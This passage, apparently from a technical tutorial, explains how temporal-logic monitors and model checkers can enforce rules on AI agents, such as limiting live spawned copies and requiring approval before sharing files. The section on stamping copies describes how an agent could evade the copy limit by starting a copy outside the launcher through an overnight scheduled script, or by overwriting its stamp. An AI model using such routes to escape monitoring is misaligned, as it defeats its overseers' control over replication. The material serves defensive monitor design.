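### Definitions that refer to themselves

Some monitors get around the problem by allowing recursive definitions. The manual of DejaVu from the California Institute of Technology has a rule for spawned threads that carries over directly to copies:

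`desc(p, c) := spawn(p, c) or previous desc(p, c) or ∃x. (previous desc(p, x) and spawn(x, c))`

c descends from p if p starts c now, if c descended from p at the previous time point, or if some existing descendant x of p starts c now. In our trace, spawn(c2, c3) adds the pair (c2, c3) and also (c0, c3), because c2 already descends from c0. The next event, spawn(c3, c4), adds (c3, c4), (c2, c4) and (c0, c4).

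We can now limit the number of live descendants of each process:

`always ∀n ∀p. ((n ← CNT(c; p) (desc(p, c) and ((not stop(c)) since ∃q. spawn(q, c)))) → n ≤ 2)`

At time point 4, n is 3 for c0, 2 for c2 and 1 for c3, so the rule correctly identifies c0 as the process with too many descendants. The same definition fixes the consent rule from the previous section, where permission for p to write to a file didn't extend to p's copies. We now allow the write if the writer or any process it descends from has consent.

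This formula needs recursion and aggregation together, and not every tool has both.

| Tool | Aggregation | Recursive definitions |
|---|---|---|
| MonPoly | yes | no |
| VeriMon | yes | yes |
| StaticMon | yes | yes |
| DejaVu | no | yes |

VeriMon is related to MonPoly, and its developers proved its algorithm correct in Isabelle. Zingg and colleagues extended the proof to recursion. StaticMon generates an optimised program for each formula.

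A recursive definition can have no solution, as with `desc(p, c) := not desc(p, c)`, or be satisfied by every relation, as with `desc(p, c) := desc(p, c)`. DejaVu prevents both by requiring every recursive use to be under `previous`, and it rejects other recursive definitions with the error "Unprotected recursive rule definition". With this restriction, `desc` at time point 0 depends only on the events at that point. At time point 1, it depends on the events there and on `desc` at time point 0, and so on. The definition therefore has exactly one solution, even if a recursive use is under a negation.

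Zingg and colleagues relax the condition for VeriMon. Any operator that looks strictly into the past satisfies it, such as `once[1,30]`, whose interval excludes 0. Future operators with a time limit may appear elsewhere in the definition, but a recursive use may not be inside one. This rules out definitions such as `d := e or next d`. Each step looks only one time point ahead, but the whole definition naturally means `eventually e`, so a monitor could wait forever for e.

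The relaxed condition allows definitions that DejaVu's past-only logic can't express. In a network security example, a host becomes tainted if it receives a message from a tainted host and its intrusion detector raises an alert within the next hour.

The definition of `desc` extends a chain only at its newer end, so if the log records spawn(c2, c3) before spawn(c0, c2), the pair (c0, c3) never appears. Zingg and colleagues give a longer definition that also attaches new links at the front of a chain or between two existing chains. Both definitions assume one event per time point. If spawn(c0, c1) and spawn(c1, c2) share a time point, neither derives that c2 descends from c0.

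Recursion is also slow. Zingg and colleagues timed both monitors on the rule that a process may report data only to its ancestors. On 800 events, VeriMon took 65 seconds and DejaVu took 8. On 4,000 events, both exceeded the two-minute limit. VeriMon needed only half a second to check a comparable formula with a plain `once` on 10,000 events. The table of ancestor-descendant pairs keeps growing, reaching 500,500 pairs after 1,000 spawns in a single chain, and VeriMon's work per event grows with it. Zingg and colleagues expect better data structures to help considerably, but think the work per event is unlikely to be made independent of the trace's length.

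### Stamping each copy with its root

An engineer might avoid recursion by having the component that launches copies record where each family began. We replace spawn(p, c) with a new event start(p, c, r), where r is the root, meaning the process at the top of the chain. In our trace, c1, c2, c3 and c4 all get the root c0. Limiting the size of a family then takes only aggregation, so MonPoly can check it:

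`always ∀n ∀r. ((n ← CNT(c; r) ((not stop(c)) since ∃p. start(p, c, r))) → n ≤ 50)`

For the chain of 1,000 spawns, the monitor now stores at most 1,000 entries instead of 500,500. It can also find a copy's family regardless of the order in which start events reach the log, because each event includes the family.

The saving comes from ignoring the structure within the family. If c2 misbehaves and we want to forbid its descendants from acting, the stamp doesn't help, because c1 has the same root as c3 and c4. The launcher could log one event for each ancestor of a new copy, but it would then be computing the transitive closure itself, and the log would grow accordingly. For rules about arbitrary ancestors, I'd use a recursive definition if the traces are short enough.

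A monitoring tool can also do the stamping. *Embedding Monitoring of First-Order Temporal Logic in a Programming Language* (2026) presents *PyDejaVu*, which combines a Python stage with first-order formulas for DejaVu. The Python code could look up each copy's root, or count live copies, which DejaVu's own logic can't do. Part of the rule is then defined in code instead of the logic, as with the script that added conjuncts for new files, and someone has to review that code.

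Stamping assumes that the launcher assigns the right root and that the agent can't change it. An environment variable, a setting that a process passes on to the processes it starts, would be a poor place for the stamp if the agent can overwrite it. But a monitor can check the stamps without recursion, because it only has to compare each copy with its parent:

`always ∀p ∀c ∀r ∀q ∀s. ((start(p, c, r) and once start(q, p, s)) → r = s)`

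`always ∀p ∀c ∀r. ((start(p, c, r) and not once ∃q ∃s. start(q, p, s)) → r = p)`

The first formula requires a copy to have the same root as its parent. The second applies when the parent has no start event of its own, and requires that parent to be the root. If both hold, every stamp is correct by induction along the chain, provided that the log contains every launch in order, with the correct parent and no reused identifiers.

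An agent can break that condition by starting a copy without going through the launcher, for example with a script that the operating system runs overnight. That copy has no start event. When it later starts copies through the launcher, the second formula requires it to be their root, so they form a new family with its own allowance of 50. The recursive definition fails in the same way, because without the missing event no chain links the new copies to c0.

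## Checking whether a set of rules is consistent

Suppose the legal department adds a cooling-off period to the sharing rule. Nobody may share a file within 48 hours of an approval, so that others have time to object:

`always ∀f ∀r. (share(f, r) → not once[0,48h] ∃u. approve(u, f))`

The sharing rule requires an approval within the last 24 hours, and the new rule forbids any approval in that period. Together they forbid all sharing, which is better to discover before the agent is deployed.

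Satisfiability gives us a test for such conflicts. Two rules R1 and R2 contradict each other if no trace satisfies `R1 and R2`. Here that test finds no problem, because an agent that never shares satisfies both rules. We also have to state what the agent is for:

`R1 and R2 and eventually ∃f ∃r. share(f, r)`

No trace satisfies this formula. The same test finds redundant rules, because R1 makes R2 redundant exactly when `R1 and not R2` is unsatisfiable. For example, a rule that requires an approval within the last seven days is redundant given the sharing rule.

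For LTL, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can always settle both questions. *A Survey on Temporal Logics* (Konur, 2010) reports that the problem is NP-complete, and so probably easier, when the only temporal operator is either `eventually` or `next`. Once we add quantifiers, no algorithm can settle every case.

### How a trace can run a program

The proof uses counter machines, which are simple computers with a numbered list of instructions and a few counters, each holding a natural number of any size. A counter machine can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or test whether the counter is zero. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide for every counter machine whether it halts.

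We can turn each machine into a set of rules that some trace satisfies exactly when the machine halts. The version here adapts an encoding by Demri and Lazić, in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*. Counter A is the number of files that the agent has created and not deleted. Counter B is the number of accounts that it has opened and not closed. Here is a small machine that sets A to 2 and then moves that number to B:

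1. Add 1 to A.
2. Add 1 to A.
3. If A is zero, go to 5. Otherwise subtract 1 from A.
4. Add 1 to B and go back to 3.
5. Halt.

| Time point | Instruction | Event | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | create(f1) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | create(f2) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | delete(f1) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | open(a1) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | delete(f2) | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | open(a2) | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | no_files | 0 | 2 |
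| 7 | 5 | halt | 0 | 2 |

Propositions `at1` to `at5` record the current instruction. Rules such as `always (at1 → ((∃f. create(f)) and next at2))` make the trace follow the program, with no events except those the program calls for. The remaining rules make the files behave like a counter:

- `always ∀f. (create(f) → not previous once create(f))` prevents the agent from creating the same file twice. A similar rule covers deletion.
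- `always ∀f. (delete(f) → once create(f))` allows the agent to delete only files that it has created.
- `always (no_files → ∀f. (once create(f) → once delete(f)))` allows the event `no_files` only when A really is zero.
- `always ∀f ∀g. ((create(f) and create(g)) → f = g)` limits each time point to one new file. Again, deletion needs a similar rule.

The same rules apply to accounts, and the last rule is `eventually at5`. A halting run of the machine gives a trace that satisfies all the rules, and any trace that satisfies them describes a halting run. An algorithm for satisfiability would therefore decide whether any given counter machine halts, which is impossible. The supply of unused names serves as the machine's memory, and it never runs out because the domain is infinite.

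Bauer and colleagues translate any sentence of ordinary first-order logic into a formula of their temporal logic that is satisfiable exactly when the sentence has a finite model. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether a first-order sentence has a finite model, so no algorithm can decide whether a formula of their logic is satisfiable.

Even when checking consistency is undecidable, a program may still be able to confirm one of the two answers. For some logics, a program can try larger and larger traces until it finds one that complies, but it may run forever if the rules are contradictory. For others, a program eventually detects every contradiction but may run forever if the rules are consistent. On infinite traces, we can also require the machine to return to some instruction infinitely often, and then no program can do either. Logicians call such problems highly undecidable.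 Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2024) note in *A general automata model for first-order temporal logics (extended version)* that satisfiability of first-order LTL is one of them.

### One free variable under each temporal operator

None of this makes a particular rulebook hard to check. It means that we need to restrict the formulas if we want an algorithm that always works. The most important restriction is the monodic fragment, which Degtyarev, Fisher and Konev, in *Monodic Temporal Resolution*, credit to Hodkinson and colleagues. A formula is monodic if every subformula whose outermost operator is temporal has at most one free variable, meaning a variable that no quantifier inside the subformula introduces. Here is how some of our rules fare, leaving out the time intervals:

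| Rule | Temporal subformula | Free variables | Monodic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sharing rule | `once ∃u. approve(u, f)` | f | yes |
| The agent closes every account | `eventually close(a)` | a | yes |
| A stopped copy never acts | `once stop(c)` | c | yes |
| Approval is for one recipient | `once ∃u. approve(u, f, r)` | f, r | no |
| Every reviewer must approve | `once approve(u, f)` | u, f | no |
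| Writing needs the creator's consent | `once consent(q, p, f)` | q, p, f | no |

Allowing two free variables can make consistency undecidable even if every predicate has a single argument. The formula `once (red(f) and blue(g))` relates f to g, and this relation can link any pairs of files, depending on when each file is red or blue. According to Degtyarev and colleagues, no program can list all the valid formulas (those true on every trace) of the fragment with two variables and one-argument predicates.

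With one free variable, all the information a trace must carry from one time point to the next concerns a single object. An object's type is the list of relevant subformulas that are true of it. With n such subformulas, there are at most 2^n types and 2^(2^n) sets of types. Without equality or counting, no formula can distinguish one file of a given type from a hundred, so only the set of types at each time point matters, and we can search for a trace by searching a finite graph. Geatti and colleagues give a simpler proof of decidability for finite traces, using automata whose states are first-order structures.

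Monodicity alone isn't enough, however. A formula with no temporal operators is trivially monodic, so the fragment contains all of ordinary first-order logic, which is already undecidable. The graph search runs into the same obstacle, because it has to determine which sets of types can occur together, and that is a question of first-order satisfiability. Dixon, Fisher and colleagues, in *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems*, list three ways to restrict the first-order part:

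- the monadic fragment, in which predicates have at most one argument;
- the two-variable fragment, which allows only two variable names;
- the guarded fragment, in which each quantifier needs an atom that contains all the variables in play, as `share(f, r)` does in the sharing rule.

The sharing rule has three variables, but we can rewrite it with two by using r first for the recipient and then for the approver:

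`always ∀f. ((∃r. share(f, r)) → once ∃r. approve(r, f))`

Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022), in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, prove that satisfiability on finite traces is EXPSPACE-complete for the two-variable monodic, monadic monodic and one-variable fragments. The memory needed can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the formula, as it can on infinite traces. Limiting the number of time points lowers the complexity to NEXPTIME, which is exponential time for an algorithm that may guess. Their language has `until` but no `since`, equality or time intervals. Konur lists the two-variable and monadic monodic fragments as decidable with both `since` and `until`.

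These theorems leave out the 24-hour deadline. If there is exactly one time point per hour, we can express the deadline with 24 nested uses of `previous`, but with one per second we would need 86,400. Dropping the deadlines can make compatible rules appear to conflict. For example, a cooling-off period of one hour is compatible with the sharing rule, because the approval can be two hours old. Without the intervals, one rule requires an earlier approval and the other forbids it.

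### Equality, counting and new objects

In the counter-machine encoding, the only rules that use equality are those that limit each time point to one new file or account, or one deletion or closure. The other rules are monadic and monodic. Without the equality rules, a trace could create three files where the program adds 1 and later delete them all at once, so the number of files would no longer match the counter. Equality therefore makes the monadic monodic fragment undecidable, even with only two variables. Degtyarev and colleagues report that the guarded monodic fragment stays decidable with equality. That fragment can't express our rule about new files in this form because no atom contains both f and g.

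A name that refers to different objects at different times can replace the second variable. If `newest` can refer to a different file at each time point, `∀f. (create(f) → f = newest)` again allows at most one new file at each time point. *Fusions of One-Variable First-Order Modal Logics* (Kontchakov, Shkatov and Wolter, 2026) treats equality with such names as equivalent to counting up to one. The paper also studies combinations of two one-variable logics, such as one about time and one about what users know, without axioms that link them. If both logics are decidable, so is their combination, but this can fail when they include equality and names that change what they refer to.

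Our limit of 50 live copies is also a counting rule. *Undecidable propositional bimodal logics and one-variable first-order linear temporal logics with counting* (Hampson and Kurucz, 2018) shows that even a little counting can make consistency undecidable. Its logic has one variable, one-argument predicates and only the future operators `eventually` and `always`. It adds a quantifier for "every other object", which is enough to express "exactly one". One example is "Every day has its unique dog", where no dog gets a second day, just as our rules can require a new file at every time point.

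Whether their logic is decidable depends on how objects enter the domain. In a constant domain, every object exists from the start, while in an expanding domain, objects can be added later but never removed. An expanding domain fits an agent that creates objects if we keep the names of deleted files in the domain.

| Domain | Finite traces | Infinite traces |
|---|---|---|
| constant | undecidable, but a search finds every consistent set | highly undecidable |
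| expanding | decidable, but Ackermann-hard | undecidable, but a search finds every contradiction |

Checking consistency is never harder with expanding domains than with constant ones. We can translate a formula for expanding domains into one for constant domains by adding a predicate `exists(x)`, requiring that it stay true once it becomes true, and restricting every quantifier to objects for which it holds. Expanding domains can be easier because a new object may arrive with any properties, and we can't distinguish it from an old one using only future-time operators. A counter encoded with such objects can therefore increase without an instruction, and machines with counters that can do this are easier to analyse than machines with exact counters.

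The easier problem is still Ackermann-hard, which means that its worst-case running time grows at least as fast as the Ackermann function. That function grows faster than any function that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Its value at (4, 2) already has 19,729 digits, so decidability here is mostly of theoretical interest.

*Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions* (Artale, Hampson and colleagues, 2025) finds the same split in two richer monodic logics, the two-variable fragment with counting and the guarded fragment with equality and changing names. On finite traces, with `next` and `eventually`, both are undecidable for constant domains and decidable but Ackermann-hard for expanding ones. Without changing names and counting, they take at most doubly exponential time to decide.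 MFOTL has a constant domain, so the decidability results for expanding domains don't carry over to it.

### Registers instead of quantifiers

The freeze quantifier, which stores a value from the current event, is a possible way around these problems. Demri and Lazić study LTL with this quantifier on traces where each event has a name and a single data value. Formulas can compare values only for equality. The table shows whether satisfiability is decidable.

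| Operators | Registers | Finite traces | Infinite traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| `next`, `until` | 1 | decidable, not primitive recursive | undecidable, but a search finds every contradiction |
| `next`, `until` | 2 | undecidable, but a search finds every consistent set | highly undecidable |
| `next`, `eventually`, `once` | 1 or 2 | undecidable, but a search finds every consistent set | highly undecidable |

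"Not primitive recursive" means the time needed for the check outgrows every function computable with the restricted loops just described. The results in the first two rows also hold with `eventually` in place of `until`.

The counter-machine encoding shows why a second register matters. With one register and future operators, we can require that no file is created or deleted twice and that, before a `no_files` event, the agent deletes every file it has created. But we can't require every deleted file to have been created earlier. A trace can contain a deletion of a file that never existed, which leaves the counter unchanged when it should have gone down. Whether a machine with such errors can halt is decidable, but deciding it can take an extreme amount of computation. Adding a second register or the operator `once` lets us rule out these errors, which makes the problem undecidable.

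The sharing rule has the same form as the missing condition, with sharing in place of deletion and approval in place of creation. A logic with one register and only future operators can't express it, even without its deadline. Otherwise, we could use the rule to repair the faulty machines and decide whether exact machines halt. A logic with `once` can express the rule easily, but is undecidable.

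Demri and Lazić obtain these results by translating formulas into register automata, which are finite-state machines that can store data values and compare them with later ones. If such an automaton reads the trace once from left to right and may guess, polynomial space is enough to decide whether it accepts at least one trace, for any number of registers. But no automaton of this kind can check that all the values in a trace are different, so they use alternating automata, which can split into parallel branches that must all accept. Whether an alternating automaton accepts at least one finite trace is still decidable with one register, but becomes undecidable with a second register or the ability to move backwards.

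### Violations that are already inevitable

Undecidability also affects a monitor meant to report violations as soon as they become inevitable, because it has to decide whether the trace so far is a bad prefix of the formula. Bauer and colleagues call this the prefix problem.

The prefix problem for LTL is PSPACE-complete. To check whether a trace is a bad prefix of a rule, we can describe the events so far in a formula, add the rule, and test whether the result is unsatisfiable. Conversely, for any formula φ, the first event of a trace has no effect on whether `next φ` holds, so a one-event trace is a bad prefix of `next φ` exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. A program that recognised every bad prefix would therefore also decide satisfiability.

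Bauer and colleagues show that satisfiability is undecidable for their first-order logic, LTL-FO, even if we fix the domain and the meaning of all function symbols. They encode Post's correspondence problem, in which we must decide whether tiles with one word on the top and another on the bottom can be arranged so that both rows spell the same text. The prefix problem for LTL-FO is therefore undecidable too, and no monitor can report every violation at the moment it becomes inevitable. Our counter machine is an example for MFOTL. If an agent must follow the machine's program and eventually reach `halt`, but the machine never halts, then the agent's first correct event already makes a violation inevitable.

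Bauer and colleagues build a monitor using what they call spawning automata. It is sound but incomplete, meaning that any violation it reports is real but it may miss others. Checking even a single finite trace is PSPACE-complete for LTL-FO, so it is probably much harder than for LTL.

### Checking a rulebook in practice

Keeping the rules within a decidable fragment gives the strongest guarantee. The theorem prover TeMP checks monodic formulas by resolution, deriving consequences from the rules until it reaches a contradiction or has nothing left to derive. Dixon and colleagues have used it on examples from several fields but find monadic monodic logic too complex for larger examples. They get better complexity bounds by requiring each object to satisfy exactly one predicate from a group at any time.

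Suppose every file is exactly one of draft, pending, approved or deleted, and exactly one of private, internal or public. Treating these as seven independent predicates would allow 128 types of file and 2^128 sets of types. Requiring exactly one predicate from each group reduces this to 12 types and 4,096 sets.

We can make some rules monodic by rewriting them. If approval is for one file and one recipient, we can give each sharing request a number n and log approve(n) and share(n). We then have to ensure that request 17 refers to the same file and recipient in both events. A prover's result applies only to the simplified rules, so a person has to check whether they match the originals, including any deadlines.

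A bounded search keeps the original rules but limits the numbers of objects and time points. With three files, each `∀f` becomes three conjuncts, and the whole rule set becomes a propositional formula that a standard solver can check. *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* takes a bounded approach to MFOTL. If the solver finds a complying trace, the rules are consistent, provided every quantifier has a guard so that additional names make no difference. If it finds none, a larger trace might still comply. For example, a rule that requires four different reviewers can't be met in a search with only three users.

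Artale and colleagues (2022) prove that, in their decidable fragments, any formula that is satisfiable on finite traces is satisfied by a trace whose length is at most doubly exponential in the formula's size. A search can therefore stop at that length, but this is little help in practice, because 2^(2^10) already has 309 digits. For full first-order temporal logic, no algorithm can compute a sufficient limit on the search, because we could use that limit to decide whether a counter machine halts.

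A search restricted to finite traces can also report a conflict that disappears on infinite ones. Suppose the agent must create a log file after every file it creates. A log file is itself a file, so it needs another log file, and so on. An agent that runs forever can comply, but one that creates a file and later stops can't.

The easiest method is to write sample traces by hand, which doesn't require a solver. One trace in which the agent does its job and obeys every rule proves that the rules are consistent. A trace that obeys R1 but breaks R2 proves that R1 doesn't make R2 redundant. Sample traces can't establish a contradiction or a redundancy, because failing to think of a trace doesn't prove that none exists. I'd still start with them, because anyone who tries to write a trace with a permitted share under the cooling-off rule will quickly find the conflict.

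An agent can be unable to comply with its rules even when they are consistent. Suppose it must share an incident report within an hour of a fault. This is consistent with the sharing rule because Ana might approve the report in time, but if she is asleep, the agent has to break one of the rules. To show that this can't happen, we would have to show that the agent has a strategy that complies whatever its users do. Finding such a strategy is called reactive synthesis, whereas satisfiability requires only a single trace in which everyone cooperates.

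## Verifying a model of the agent before it runs

An agent can break its rules even when they are consistent. Model checking checks for such violations before deployment by examining every possible run of a model of the agent. Engineers do this routinely for models with finitely many states. But an agent that can create files has infinitely many states, even if it never keeps more than one file at a time, because that file could have any name.

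### A database that actions update

*Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services* (Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues, 2012) focuses on business processes, but the parts of its models also fit an agent. In a data-centric dynamic system, a database holds the current facts, actions compute the next database from the current one, and external services supply new values. The model doesn't specify how a service picks its answer, so it includes a run for every possible answer.

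Suppose an agent works with one temporary file at a time and deletes it before making the next. At the start, its database contains only `Agent(c0)`.

| Action | Allowed when | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| make | there is no file | `Agent(p) ⇝ Agent(p), Temp(new(p))` |
| approve | there is a file | `Agent(p) ⇝ Agent(p)`; `Temp(f) ⇝ Temp(f), Approved(f)` |
| share | the file is approved | `Agent(p) ⇝ Agent(p)`; `Temp(f) ⇝ Temp(f), Sending(f)`; `Approved(f) ⇝ Approved(f)` |
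| delete | there is a file | `Agent(p) ⇝ Agent(p)` |

The left side of ⇝ is a query on the current database, and the right side lists the facts that go into the next one. A fact disappears unless an effect copies it, which is how `delete` removes the file. The term `new(p)` calls a service that returns a file name. For now, the model leaves out users, recipients and the 24-hour limit.

No algorithm can verify all such models. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues prove this even for rules of the form `always p`, where p is a single proposition. The reason is that an agent can follow the program of a counter machine from the previous section, using its files and accounts as the counters, and it then obeys `always not halt` exactly when the machine never halts. The difficulty comes from a database that can grow without limit, and simplifying the logic won't help because the rule already contains no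 quantifiers.

### Limits on a run and limits on a state

A model is run-bounded if there is a number b such that no run has more than b different values across all its databases. It is state-bounded if there is a number b such that no single database has more than b different values. Every run-bounded model is state-bounded, but a run of a state-bounded model can go through infinitely many values if it drops old ones.

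Here are two more agents to compare with the first. One keeps every account it opens:

`open: Agent(p) ⇝ Agent(p), Account(new(p)); Account(a) ⇝ Account(a)`

The other starts a fixed number of copies. Its database begins with three numbered slots, and each slot gets one copy:

`start: Slot(s) ⇝ Slot(s), Copy(name(s)); Copy(c) ⇝ Copy(c)`

| Agent | Values in one run | Values in one state | Bounded? |
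|---|---|---|---|
| deletes each temporary file before making the next | unlimited | at most 2 | by state only |
| keeps every account | unlimited | unlimited | no |
| starts three copies | at most 6 | at most 6 | by run and by state |

The service `name` is deterministic. It always returns the same answer for the same slot, so repeating `start` adds nothing. The service `new` is nondeterministic and can return a different name each time, as a person or a random generator would.

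Bagheri Hariri and colleagues prove a decidability result for each of two versions of the μ-calculus, a logic that describes states and their possible successors. The propositional μ-calculus can express everything that LTL can. In the two versions they study, quantifiers range over the objects in the current database.

- For run-bounded models with deterministic services, a formula may go on referring to an object after the agent has deleted it.
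- For state-bounded models with nondeterministic services, a formula may refer to an object only as long as it stays in the database.

With the more restricted logic, we have to decide what a deletion means. For example, "every file eventually gets an approval" can mean that each file must remain until someone approves it, or that deleting a file ends the need for approval.

### Finding out whether a limit exists

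Both properties are undecidable. No algorithm can determine, for every model, whether the number of values in a run is bounded or whether the number in a state is bounded.

Checking a particular state bound is easier. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) shows that we can decide whether a model that starts within a given bound stays within it. One way is to block every action that would exceed the bound, then verify that the model never reaches a state where an action is blocked. We could try bounds of 1, 2, 3 and so on, but this search would never end for the agent that keeps every account.

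Bagheri Hariri and colleagues also give conditions that a program can check in polynomial time from the text of the actions. The condition for run bounds is weak acyclicity, which is defined on a graph with a node for each column of each table. An ordinary arrow connects two columns if an action copies a value from the first to the second, and a special arrow connects them if an action passes the value to a service and stores the answer in the second. The model is weakly acyclic if no cycle contains a special arrow.

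The agent with three copies passes the check because its only special arrow goes from `Slot` to `Copy`, and no arrow leads back. If each copy could start another, with `Copy(c) ⇝ Copy(c), Copy(name(c))`, there would be a special arrow from `Copy` to itself. A run could then contain `name(c0)`, `name(name(c0))` and so on without end.

The condition for state bounds is generate-recall acyclicity. It uses a similar graph, with one node per table, and forbids any cycle that leads through a special arrow to another cycle. The agent that keeps its accounts has this pattern. `Agent` copies itself, so the calls to `new` never stop, and `Account` copies itself, so the answers accumulate. A model can also grow without copying anything. If every object replaces itself with two new ones, their number can go from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. The condition correctly rejects this model too.

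The temporary-file agent fails the basic condition because `approve` and `share` copy `Temp`. It passes a relaxed version, which allows the pattern if the action that brings in new values can't happen in the same step as the actions that keep old ones. Only `make` brings in a new file, and it doesn't copy the old one.

These conditions guarantee a limit, but a model can fail them and still have one. They ignore the "allowed when" column, for example. If the account agent may open an account only while it has fewer than 100, its database can't grow for ever, but the model still fails the conditions.

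### Reusing names to get a finite model

From the starting state, `make` can lead to infinitely many databases, one for each file name. A database with `Temp(f1)` and one with `Temp(f7)` differ only in the name, though, and none of the four actions depends on what a file is called. Anything that can happen after one can happen after the other, with f7 in place of f1. We can therefore keep one database of each kind and reuse old names wherever possible. A constraint in the model rules out a file with the name c0. This leaves four states, each of which also contains `Agent(c0)`:

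| State | Facts about the file | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 (make) |
| 1 | `Temp(f1)` | 2 (approve), 0 (delete) |
| 2 | `Temp(f1)`, `Approved(f1)` | 2 (approve), 3 (share), 0 (delete) |
| 3 | `Temp(f1)`, `Approved(f1)`, `Sending(f1)` | 2 (approve), 3 (share), 0 (delete) |

The sharing rule, without its deadline, is now

`always ∀f. (Sending(f) → Approved(f))`

The agent is sending a file only in state 3, and the file is approved in that state. The rule therefore holds in every run of the original model, including runs with a million different files.

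One file name is enough because deletion and creation are separate steps. If the agent replaced its file in a single step, we would need to alternate between two names. With only f1, replacing the file would look the same as keeping it in the finite model.

Bagheri Hariri and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs the finite model directly, since a program can't start from the infinite one. The algorithm may introduce a new name where an old one would have worked, but on a state-bounded model this happens only finitely many times. De Giacomo and colleagues calculate that their version needs at most 2b + N names if no state contains more than b objects and no action has more than N parameters. For an agent with at most two objects per state and one parameter per action, that is five names. The number of states can still grow exponentially with the size of the model.

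In a run-bounded model, each object keeps its name for the whole run, so formulas can mention copies that have stopped. For the agent with three copies, we need one case for each pattern of equal and different names. Once the list of names is finite, `∃c` becomes an "or" over that list. In effect, each object gets its own proposition, so an ordinary propositional model checker can check the formula.

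### Rules about deleted files

The finite model makes f1, deletes it and makes f1 again. The original agent could run for ever without repeating a name, but we can't learn this from the finite model. The restricted logic avoids wrong answers by excluding such questions. De Giacomo and colleagues give a similar example of a warehouse, where their logic can't express that a shipped item could come back, because the item leaves the database in between.

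If we add a table of deleted files and copy it at every step, we can ask whether the agent ever shares a file whose name it has deleted before. But the table gains an entry with each new name the agent deletes, so the model is no longer state-bounded and the decidability result no longer applies.

We can often use a register, which De Giacomo and colleagues describe as a table that holds a single entry. For example, suppose we want to verify that the agent never shares a deleted file. Whenever the agent deletes a file and the register is empty, the model may store the file's name there, and the name then stays. If the agent shares a deleted file in any run, then in some run it shares a file whose name is in the register. So we only need to verify that the agent never shares the file named in the register. The register adds only one value to each state.

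A register doesn't help when we need an assumption about all deleted files. Suppose the agent is safe only because the file system guarantees that names never repeat. We then have to consider exactly those runs in which no name repeats, and we can't identify them by watching one name.

We also can't simply switch to a more expressive logic. Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues prove in *Verification and Monitoring for First-Order LTL with Persistence-Preserving Quantification* that verifying first-order LTL formulas is undecidable, even on a model with one object per state, if the formulas can refer to objects that have left the database. Suppose an agent can produce any sequence of events and its database contains only the latest one. All its runs satisfy a formula φ exactly when `not φ` is unsatisfiable, so a procedure for verifying this agent would also decide satisfiability, which is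 undecidable. They also prove that verifying state-bounded models is decidable, on both finite and infinite traces, if formulas can refer only to objects that stay in the database.

Published results conflict on whether μ-calculus verification is decidable for state-bounded models when formulas can refer to deleted objects. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues say it is undecidable. Calvanese and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that it is decidable if renaming objects doesn't affect what the model can do, which is true of models like ours. The newer result is plausible because a μ-calculus formula can refer to only as many objects at once as it has variables, whereas a first-order LTL formula can impose conditions on all the objects in a run together, as the counter-machine encoding does. Our rules are about whole runs, so the 2018 proof wouldn't show that verifying them is decidable.

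### Making an agent bounded

De Giacomo and colleagues work in the situation calculus, a logical language that describes when an action is possible and how it changes each fact. Their theories are bounded if each table has a limited number of entries in every situation the agent can reach. For example, a warehouse with k storage places and a shipping dock never holds more than k + 1 items, although infinitely many may pass through it. Verifying a bounded theory is decidable with the same restricted kind of logic, even if we know only part of the initial state. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so some cases need exponential time.

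The simplest way to make a theory bounded is to block any action that would exceed a limit, as when a phone blocks new photos because its memory is full. However, an agent can get stuck at the limit unless it has some way of removing things. Another way is to let each action add no more entries than it removes, as when a new favourite site replaces an old one in a menu.

Facts can also fade, starting at full strength, losing some with each step and eventually disappearing unless renewed. We can use this to model the 24-hour limit in the sharing rule. An approval starts at strength 24, loses one at each hourly clock tick and disappears at zero. An approval given at 09:10 then expires at 09:00 the next day, ten minutes early, so a proof for this stricter rule also covers the real one. De Giacomo and colleagues note that fading by the clock requires a limit on the number of actions between ticks.

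Actual times and amounts of money need a different method, because 5 and 500 are not interchangeable the way f1 and f7 are. *Linear-Time Verification of Data-Aware Processes Modulo Theories via Covers and Automata* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2023) presents a method for processes with a fixed number of variables, which can hold numbers or entries from a database that the process only reads. In one example, a customer chooses five products, and the shop must never ship an order that costs more than the customer's balance. The method searches for a run that breaks this rule. At each step, it stores a formula that describes all the values the variables could have, instead of listing them.

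The search finds a violation if there is one, but otherwise it may run forever, because new formulas can keep appearing. Gianola and colleagues identify classes of processes for which only finitely many different formulas arise, so the search always stops. One such class allows comparisons between numbers but no addition, and restricts how the database's entries refer to one another. The shop is outside this class because it adds up prices. The processes that Gianola and colleagues study also have a fixed number of variables, so they can't store an ever-growing list of accounts.

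### When propositional logic is enough

Some programs can be specified without quantifiers. *Expressing Interesting Properties of Programs in Propositional Temporal Logic* (Wolper, 1986) shows that propositional temporal logic can express many more properties of a program if the program is data-independent, meaning that its behaviour doesn't depend on the specific data it handles.

The sharing rule illustrates this. Suppose the model marks at most one file in each run, chosen arbitrarily, and treats all other files as a single value, "other". We replace the rule by

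`always (shared_marked → once approved_marked)`

This formula is ordinary LTL. The mark doesn't affect what the agent does, so if the agent could ever share some file f7 without approval, it could also do so in a run where f7 is the marked file, and that run would violate the formula. Unlike the earlier `approved` flag, `approved_marked` applies to one file, and checking all runs covers every file.

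A program that only copies values needs very few representatives. If it also compares them, for example to avoid overwriting a file, one "other" value is not enough, because two other files may or may not have the same name. We then need enough names to represent every pattern of equal and different values that the program can store. The four-state model above is based on the same reasoning.

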